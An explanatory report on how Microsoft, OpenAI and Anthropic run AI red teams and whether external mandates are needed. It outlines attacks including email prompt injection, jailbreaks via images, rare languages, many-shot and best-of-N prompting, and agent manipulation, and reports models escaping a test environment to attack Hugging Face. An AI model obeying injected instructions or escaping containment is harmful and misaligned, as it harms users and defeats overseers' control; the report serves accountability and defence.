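# Corporate AI Red Teams: Purpose, Accountability and the Case for External Mandates

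## What a red team is and what AI companies mean by the term

A red team is a group assigned to attack its own side's system or plan to find weaknesses. Armies used red teams first, computer security specialists then adopted the practice, and AI companies now apply it to their models. An AI red team tries to make a model, or a product built on one, behave in ways its developer does not want, such as giving instructions for a weapon or disclosing someone's private data. A weakness that the team has demonstrated and recorded is called a finding.

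A large AI company usually controls both the testing of its models and the decisions that follow. It trains the model, and its own employees or testers it has hired attack it. Its managers judge how serious the findings are and decide whether to deploy, delay, change or withhold the model. The company also writes the system card, the document that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and has wide discretion over how much of the red team's work to include.

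Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders at least to check developers' own testing. They see two weaknesses in it. A developer cannot foresee every risk its system poses to the outside world, and one in a hurry to launch has a motive to narrow its safety team's scope or press for early approval. They call this companies "grading their own homework". At the Council on Foreign Relations' launch event for *Red Team*, Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for the book, used nearly the same words about institutions of every kind. Zenko saw red teams as the solution to self-grading, but Brundage and colleagues think internal testing has the same problem, because the company that profits from the model also controls the test.

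CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which reports on a workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, accepts that companies have reasons to keep their red-teaming methods private. The details can be proprietary, and revealing how a company searches for vulnerabilities carries its own security risks. Workshop participants from all backgrounds still wanted more openness.

### From war games to chatbots

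The colours come from the Prussian army. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the army's adoption of Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game, to 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. In an interview with The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, Zenko traces the phrase "red team" to the Soviet Red Army and the 1960s, when American analysts used war games to estimate how an adversary they knew little about would respond. The two accounts are compatible, since American planners may have inherited the colour and found that it suited the Soviet Union.

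The US National Security Agency brought the method to computers in the 1980s, when it used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. AI researchers later borrowed the term from computer security. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Zenko's definition of red teaming, as quoted in NDU Press's review of *Red Team*, covers simulations, "vulnerability probes, and alternative analysis", the last of which deliberately challenges the assumptions behind a plan. AI companies have narrowed the term mainly to vulnerability probes, and Majumdar and colleagues object to this. A red team in the older sense would start before the product existed and ask whether AI was the right answer to the problem at all, whereas most AI red teams receive a model that the company has already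 built.

### Attacking an organisation and attacking a model

The official US definition of a security red team, in NIST's glossary entry *red team*, is a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. Its purpose is to show what damage a successful attack would do and which defences work. Because the target is the enterprise, the team may use whatever a real intruder would, such as a software flaw, a deceptive email or an unlocked side door.

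A US Army exercise shows how red teaming works. The Army had a plan to defend its part of the NIPRNET, the American military's unclassified network, and wanted to test the plan before relying on it. According to The CyberWire, staff built a replica of the entire network on a test range in San Antonio and installed the defences there. They then told the Army's in-house red team to break through using the tactics of Titan Rain, a real series of intrusions. The red team failed, so the Army's leadership approved the plan.

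The best-known public exercise in AI red teaming, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, looked quite different. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from various companies in a competition that the White House co-hosted. Some participants typed prompts to try to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, while others tried to extract a fake credit card number. CSET pointed out that this need not involve hacking in the ordinary sense, and that some experts thought it was closer to stress-testing software. The competition also left out attacks that a security team would think of early, such as stealing the model. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported that the following year's event was less flashy and more procedural, and aimed to simulate a realistic evaluation.

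Testers who red-team a model for weapons-related capabilities need to know whether its answer about a toxin or a virus would really help someone. Skill at writing prompts is not enough to judge this, so Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, advise red teams to consult chemists or virologists. Outsiders cannot easily establish how long such work lasts. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and found that engagements generally ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. But their review relied on public reports, and developers deliberately withhold details of chemical, biological and nuclear work, so it could easily have missed weapons-related red teaming that lasted months.

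Security and AI red teams have also had little to do with each other. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the steps that security teams take first, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning the target. Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge because a real attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Their opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software and that rules from computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

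Programmers can often fix a security hole in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. An AI red team may therefore report a weakness that nobody can fully fix, and its employer must then decide whether to release the model anyway.

People who do red teaming disagree about what it is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described it as a simulated attack to find technical risks, while a risk-management specialist described it as closer to content moderation, a check in advance that the model will not produce harmful output.

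### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and bug bounty

Companies and commentators often use "red teaming" for any kind of AI testing. This section distinguishes four activities by who does each one, what standard they test against, and who receives the result.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what standard | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The developer's staff, hired testers or automated attackers | The team's instructions, which may define harm closely or hardly at all | Usually the developer |
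| Evaluation | The developer or an outside evaluator | A measure chosen for the test, often a score on fixed questions | Whoever commissioned the test; developers publish some scores |
| Audit | An independent, qualified party | A stated standard, such as a law, accepted industry practice or the company's own claims | The company's leadership, sometimes a regulator, and the public in summary |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders who accept the company's rules | The company's list of faults it will pay for | The company, which pays for reports it accepts |

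Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. Red teaming is adversarial evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with benchmarking, which gives every model the same fixed inputs, whereas a red teamer changes the attack in response to what the model does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated attack methods make red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking, and it quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests.

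A red team can prove that a model has a weakness, but failing to find one does not prove that there is none, because another team with more time or a better idea might have succeeded. CSET's workshop participants found that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

An audit, by contrast, checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. An auditor might never attack the model, but instead read records, interview staff and check that the red team did what the system card reports. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. In a bug bounty, the company pays people who find flaws and need not choose them in advance. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) treated auditing,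 red team exercises and "bias and safety bounties" as separate mechanisms, before the rush of commercial chatbots led people to confuse the terms.

### Harm to the company and harm to others

A security red team works mainly for the organisation it attacks. Sinha and colleagues say these teams have traditionally been concerned with harm to that organisation, mostly economic or reputational. AI red teams look for this kind of harm too. A chatbot that insults customers loses its maker money and embarrasses it, and a thief who copies a model takes the company's most valuable property.

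Red teams may also look for harm to others. The victim can be a user, as when a chatbot worsens someone's mental illness, or someone who has never used the product, as when a criminal uses a model to automate an attack on a hospital's computers. Harm to the company and harm to others often occur together. If a model leaks a real credit card number, the cardholder is harmed first, and the company is harmed when the leak becomes public. The theft of a model harms its owner and may also harm the public once the thief has removed the model's safeguards.

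The hard cases are those where the company's interests differ from the public's. Help with a biological weapon might do immense damage to people who could never trace it to a particular model, while a slightly rude answer can get wide press coverage and injure nobody. A company that ranked findings by harm to itself would wrongly put the rude answer first, even if its red team were busy and skilful. This is part of the worry behind the charge of "security theater". CSET noticed a similar split by employer. Commercial developers may care most about product safety, including false answers and banned content, while national security bodies look for harm on the scale of a society. National security concerns drove earlier efforts to red-team models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

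### Two meanings of "mandate"

A red team's "mandate" can mean either its employer's instructions or a legal duty to carry out testing. "Charter" is a clearer word for the employer's instructions, which cover what to test, for whom, and with what powers. An external mandate is a binding requirement, set by a law or a regulator, about adversarial testing, its reporting or its audit. A company can give its red team a generous charter without any external mandate, and may still decide much of the charter itself under a strict one.

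Charters can fail for practical reasons. Zenko told The Parallax that companies often scope a security test so narrowly that it becomes pointless, or warn staff beforehand, which makes them unusually alert on the day. He also stressed that a red team advises and does not make decisions. His most heartbreaking example was the red team of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which repeatedly smuggled items past airport screening in the 1990s and reported this up the chain of command, but almost nothing changed.

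Feffer and colleagues measured a smaller part of this problem, how the wording of the instructions for a single exercise affects its results. They took five real instruction texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. Using the same automated attacker and method throughout, they generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples of harm also led to more successful attacks, while including an explicit definition of harm led to fewer. Because the attacker was automated, the size of the effect in human teams is unknown. But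 the experiment suggests that a red team's results depend partly on the instructions the company wrote, and not only on the model.

An external mandate needs a clear definition of red teaming. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to report red-team results to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the order's definition of AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". This definition does not specify how long the testing must last, how skilled the testers must be or which harms they must look for, so it would cover both an afternoon of organised prompting and a long investigation by virologists. CSET warned in 2023 that a testing requirement without a shared definition of red teaming would be wide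 open to interpretation, and under such a rule the company doing the testing would be the first to interpret it.

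## How the largest AI companies set up their red teams

Most of what outsiders know about company red teams comes from the companies' own papers and blog posts. Two papers describe the work step by step. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* covers the testers OpenAI recruits from outside, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's in-house team. Together they follow a new model from the decision to test it to the final report, and show how many of the choices along the way the company makes.

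### One model's route through a red team

The company first decides whether to run a test. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its frontier models since it launched the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Microsoft's team tests both models and the products built on them. Neither company's program is described in enough detail to show who inside the company requests a test, or whether the red team can insist on testing something a product manager doesn't want tested.

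The next step is to decide what to test. At OpenAI, internal teams generally make the initial selection because they have seen the early evaluation results and know which new abilities the developers expect. They also consider where earlier products had problems with the company's content policies and how people will probably use the new one. Ideally, they record what could go wrong in each area, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while misinformation and biased images mattered more for DALL·E 3, an image generator. Outside testers can add to the list once they join, but OpenAI chooses them to fit the list, so it may never invite an expert in a subject that its own staff overlooked.

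Microsoft's team starts from the harm a system might do and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it, which rules some attacks out. A small model that cannot read Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, will not follow harmful instructions written in it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues would not spend time on that attack. The team also looks at where a customer will use the model, since a model can do more damage summarising patients' records than helping with a short story.

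The company then decides which version of the model testers receive and when. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do by itself and leaves developers time to act on the results. But an early version is harder to use and may be less capable than the finished model, and later changes can make the findings obsolete. A version with every planned safeguard is closer to the product, though it may lack the live service's monitoring and enforcement. Testers can attack exactly what customers use only after release, when customers are already using it. If a system card reports red teaming without identifying the version tested, readers cannot tell whether the results apply to the released model.

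The attackers can be employees, individual experts, university groups, specialist firms, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models. OpenAI weighs timing, expertise and the sensitivity of its intellectual property when choosing between insiders and outsiders, and it may keep the work in-house when legal problems make outside testing impractical. It also warns that early access may give outside red teamers with research or business interests an unfair head start on their competitors.

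Testers also receive instructions and access to the model. OpenAI gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks. When it wants more structured results, it specifies in advance which areas to test and which kinds of attacker to imagine. Some testers send prompts from their own programs, while others use the ordinary product or a special platform that shows several of the model's answers side by side and asks set questions about them. OpenAI gives no standard length for a campaign, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give none for Microsoft's operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether a launch date cut a test short.

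When an attack works, OpenAI's testers record the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, and a risk level (such as low, medium or high) with their reasons. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing company policy covers the example and whether the answer violates it. If no policy applies, they can write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. An outside virologist might rate an answer as high risk and then learn that the company does not count it as a violation. OpenAI accepts that testers and companies can disagree about what is safe or acceptable, but it describes no procedure for settling such disagreements.

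Grading is also technically hard because a model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next time, whereas an engineer can usually reproduce a flaw in ordinary software. Microsoft's team therefore repeats its prompts. To look for gender bias in an image generator, it wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the resulting images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but not the tally, so readers cannot judge how strong the bias was.

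Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to develop the fixes. OpenAI's staff turn some findings into automated evaluations. Open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3, for example, exposed gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, self-harm imagery and sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the testers'. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the language model that writes DALL·E 3's image requests had refused or sufficiently rewritten each forbidden prompt. OpenAI could repeat this test on later versions with little effort, even after the original testers had left.

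### Microsoft's central team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The team first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that could fool older machine-learning models, such as classifiers. Its work grew as Microsoft added language models to its products, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* names Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a co-author of the 2025 paper, as the team's head.

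The team describes every attack in the same terms: the system, the person the testers are imitating, the steps of the attack, the weakness that lets it work, and the damage that follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The assistant cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text in the email, so it may show the link, and the user may click it. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

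Red teams can imitate vulnerable users as well as attackers. Microsoft's testers have played people who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked hard to extract it, and they criticise safety research for concentrating on deliberate attacks.

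Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request across an image. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A team that tested only the model would have missed most of this. In a video-processing product, an outdated software component unrelated to AI let an attacker upload a malicious file and possibly reach Microsoft's internal resources.

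The team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free software framework that generates variations of prompts, runs known attacks automatically and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust automated scoring for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but rely on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. They leave standard safety benchmarks to other teams at Microsoft, because a benchmark can only measure harms that have already been defined.

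Microsoft alternated several rounds of red teaming with repairs to its Phi-3 language models. Its red team later tested the multilingual Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Safety training in English alone had carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that it would carry over to languages with much less training data.

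The paper is good evidence of what Microsoft's red team does but weak evidence of how well the team does it. It doesn't report how many problems the team found, how they broke down by severity or what share were fixed. None of its five case studies names the product, and only the one about the video software reports a fix. Microsoft's staff chose which lessons and cases to publish. The red team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also define the categories of harmful content, following the company's own standard.

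In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, and conceded that no internal team could cover every language, region and specialist field. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes outside expertise as "no longer supplemental to red teaming" and in many cases essential. Through the alliance, the red team has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, some of which study how attackers can manipulate AI systems and others how AI can help defenders. Microsoft asks for no product or result in return, which protects the researchers' independence but also means that they need not test anything Microsoft sells. Microsoft is also assembling a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations directly. The announcement does not state the size of the gifts or what access the specialists will have,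 and both will affect how much the alliance adds to the in-house team's work.

### OpenAI's experts, automated attackers and Preparedness Framework

OpenAI makes decisions about the gravest risks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The current published version (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,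 or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a model rated High, and while the model is still in development for one rated Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

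Outside experts contribute to these ratings by judging capabilities that a fixed test may miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company did this for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios from beginning to end on a "helpful-only" model, which it had trained to answer all requests, including harmful ones. The specialists scored how useful the model's guidance would be to someone like themselves and how useful it would be to a novice. The novice scores are relevant to the High threshold, which depends on how much a model helps novices, and OpenAI included the results in its assessment before release. However, no novices took part, so these scores are expert opinions about what a novice could do.

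OpenAI calls this exercise "expert probing" and distinguishes it from red teaming, which it now defines as stress-testing particular safeguards. Its 2024 paper used "red teaming" more broadly, to include scientists assessing how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Readers comparing OpenAI's older and newer system cards could therefore mistake a change of label for a change in the amount of testing.

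For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, outside assessors reviewed an experiment instead of running one. To test whether a criminal could retrain the model to reach the High level in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI's own staff retrained it to be as dangerous as they could. The assessors spent several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. It argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and skill to repeat the work. If so, the assessors could catch mistakes in the experiment but still depended on OpenAI to run it properly.

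The Framework has no threshold for much of what OpenAI's red teamers look for. Their example questions cover subjects such as legal errors, election campaigning, privacy and racial bias. A serious finding in one of these areas may lead OpenAI to change a policy or add a safeguard, but it is not enough by itself for OpenAI to classify a model as High or Critical.

Automated attacks have mainly served to train models. OpenAI's earliest red teaming relied mostly on people, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). In July 2026 it presented GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, while the defending models earn theirs by resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then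 used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, but it does not make GPT-Red available to the public.

OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios that had not been used in its training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of them, while human red teamers succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that was running a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

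These figures are OpenAI's own and cover only prompt injection, not the whole range of harms that human testers look for. OpenAI does not state whether the people and the machine had the same time or number of attempts. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The training therefore worked against this attacker, but a person or model that attacks differently might succeed more often.

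OpenAI does not mention the Preparedness Framework in its account of GPT-Red. GPT-Red's attacks clearly feed into training, but it is unclear whether they also count in the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The group is more closely connected to the containment tests that OpenAI introduced after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models now continuously try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how many the group reviews.

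The organisation behind the Framework has also changed, though the extent of the change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin was concerned that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Jain may provide that overview, but has many other duties, unlike a dedicated team.

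The rules may soon change too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced its first Critical rating, for its model Astra's cybersecurity capabilities.

### Anthropic's two kinds of testing

Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which it placed under its policy division, and separate Safeguards staff who work on defences. For example, the Frontier Red Team tries to find out whether Claude, Anthropic's model, could give someone growing a dangerous virus help good enough to matter. Safeguards researchers try to find out whether that person could get past the protections, and how to stop them.

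Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has about 15 researchers, according to a summary of Fortune's reporting in the news digest 1440. They try to breach Claude's safeguards to see whether it could carry out cyberattacks, help develop biological weapons or do other serious damage. They have also worked with the US Department of Energy to test whether Claude would disclose nuclear information. The team's interest in such threats goes back to early work on biological risks. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, Anthropic warned that bad actors might eventually extract dangerous biological knowledge from smaller or specially adapted models, and urged developers to share such findings with one another and with selected government agencies.

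Some of the team's research does not involve attacking Claude. Anthropic reports on the team's website that, as an experiment, Claude ran a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Another study found that language models without special cybersecurity training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers once researchers gave them suitable tools. Anthropic worked with an outside firm, Pattern Labs, on the 2025 cybersecurity evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

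The Safeguards Research Team deals with risks that arise after a model's release. *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* lists ten members at the team's launch. The team develops defences such as Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' inputs and Claude's answers, and looks for ways round such defences. One is many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. Another is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker keeps sending altered versions of the same request until one succeeds. The team also works on automated red teaming.

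The two groups' work overlaps, since both try to defeat Claude's safeguards. The launch announcement also does not make clear who performs the routine safety checks before a release. Other Safeguards staff may do them, so the research team's published attacks do not show how thoroughly Anthropic checks each new model.

### The three companies compared

Published figures on the size of these teams are hard to compare. Anthropic's figure of 15 researchers covers one specialised group. Microsoft's 2025 paper has 26 authors, but some may work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI divides its testing among employees, recruited experts and automated attackers, so a count of its staff would leave out much of the testing.

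The companies also publish different things. Microsoft has released its method and software, but few results for named products. OpenAI summarises outside assessments in its system cards, and its agreements require third-party assessors to get its approval before they publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will also work as embedded evaluators with access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has its own website, where the company chooses which studies appear.

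The table leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and their absence is no sign that they disclose less than the other three.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Not disclosed in the 2025 paper | Leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement report to the head of safety | Frontier Red Team under policy; Safeguards Research Team's line not disclosed at its launch |
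| Size | Not disclosed in the 2025 paper | Not disclosed in the 2024 paper | About 15 in the Frontier Red Team; ten named members of the Safeguards Research Team at its launch |
| Scope | Models and complete products; security flaws and harmful content | Broad testing of models and products; the Preparedness Framework covers three severe risks | Frontier Red Team: dangerous capabilities. Safeguards researchers: defences and ways round them |
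| Outside experts | Specialists for some operations; a wider network planned under EXTRA | Recruited experts, specialist organisations and embedded evaluators | Pattern Labs for cybersecurity; US Department of Energy for nuclear information |
| Automation | PyRIT, with people making the harder judgements | GPT-Red for prompt injection; strong models attack the containment system | Safeguards researchers work on automated red teaming |
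| Publication | Method, software and five case studies without product names | System cards, research papers and outside reports that OpenAI has approved | Selected studies on the Frontier Red Team's website |

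## Whether the teams serve security or reputation

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has an unusual charter, with instructions to publicise its findings as well as to test Claude, Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. The team sat in the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. The comparable teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to research and technical security. In August 2025 the Anthropic team started its own blog and gave its first talk at DEF CON, about how well Claude did in hacking contests.

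Anthropic's red team ran thousands of tests in high-risk areas, and its assessments led the company to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security against theft and stronger filters on questions about weapons. Logan Graham, the team's leader, told Goldman that its job was to protect society from Anthropic's own models.

Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University who studies AI red teaming, told Goldman that where a red team sits in a company shapes its incentives. In her view, Anthropic's decision to place its team in the policy division showed that it saw catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought the placement probably gave the company leverage in Washington, and that it showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Even when every result is accurate, the reporting line can influence which risks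 are studied. A head of policy needs evidence that officials will care about, so researchers who report to one have a reason to study cyberattacks before, say, bad advice about debt.

Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team to produce evidence for both the company's decisions and public debate. He expected its work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, but said its main purpose was to learn about safety. Anthropic had told the White House to expect "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and Clark said this forecast came directly from the team's tests. He trusted the tests because Anthropic had never published them, so no model could have learned the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tests.

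Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, proposed judging Anthropic's seriousness by whether it would put its business interests second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. He said nobody could know the answer in 2025, partly because the company's leaders might have changed by the time it faced that decision.

Anthropic has since put the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, with two other research teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (11 March 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the unit's initial staff at around 30. Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit, and Anthropic put Sarah Heck in charge of the Public Policy team, which promotes the company's positions to governments.

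The red team is therefore further from the company's lobbying than it was in 2025, but it has the same boss and still addresses policymakers. Anthropic's web page for the team, *Frontier Red Team*, lists decision-makers in national security, policy and industry as the audience for its evidence. In *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business that Graham had publicly called for such standards in July 2026.

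### Three purposes

A company may run a red team to prevent harm to other people, to protect itself from embarrassment, or to influence customers and lawmakers. All three motives give it a reason to look for weaknesses, but they lead to different choices about what to test and whom to tell. A company trying to prevent harm looks first for the most serious dangers and tells whoever can reduce them, perhaps only a government laboratory. A company that mainly fears embarrassment looks for flaws a journalist might find, fixes them and publishes little. A company seeking influence has a reason to choose striking tests and publish them widely, because it needs an audience.

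Safety helps Anthropic sell. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that "businesses value trust and reliability". A Salesforce manager said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Safety may also help win government contracts. Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department official, told Goldman that companies known for safety and transparency help to shape the rules and gain access to the most valuable work. However, Kahn attributes much of Claude's success to its skill at writing software, so it is hard to say how many sales the safety work brings in.

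When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in September 2026, it treated all of these concerns as risks to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that fast-developing models could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". This is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a prospectus has to explain how events might hurt shareholders, whatever else the company cares about.

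Anthropic's nuclear testing shows how one result can serve every purpose. In April 2024 specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would disclose dangerous nuclear information. According to Goldman, the tests found that Anthropic's models could not disclose sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic and the agency later built a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing and that the company already uses it on conversations with Claude.

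Testing whether AI will share sensitive nuclear information might stop someone from getting help with a weapon. It also protects Anthropic from a headline about a chatbot that explained how to build a bomb, and it has promotional value. Anthropic gave the news of the testing to Axios first, and *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the company's belief that no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before. Axios expected the testing to lead to similar partnerships with other agencies.

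Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theater. She objects, as AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* explains, that a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The clean test result is consistent with her view. But Anthropic could not have been confident that Claude lacked such knowledge without asking people cleared to recognise it, so the test was useful even if the classifier adds little.

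### Why a sincere company may still test too little

A company that tests too little is not necessarily insincere, though some critics assume it is. Suppose that a company has finished its planned tests and its red team asks for another week. The week would cost $20 million, mostly in delayed sales, and would cut the chance that the model causes $10 billion of harm from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. That would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so society would gain more from the week than it costs.

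The company, however, would bear only 10 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the rest. Its own expected gain is therefore $5 million, far less than the $20 million cost, so it stops testing and releases the model. The managers have compared the company's costs with its benefits, as managers usually do, and nobody has lied or ignored the red team.

Now suppose that the same week of testing would also halve a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion scandal, and that the company would bear the whole loss. The lower risk is worth an expected $50 million to the company, so it continues testing. The public gets the extra protection because the company wants to protect its reputation.

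Leaving scandals aside, a test pays for the company only if *s* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the company's share of the harm, *d* the reduction in the probability of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of the test. In the example, the company would have to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm for the extra week to pay.

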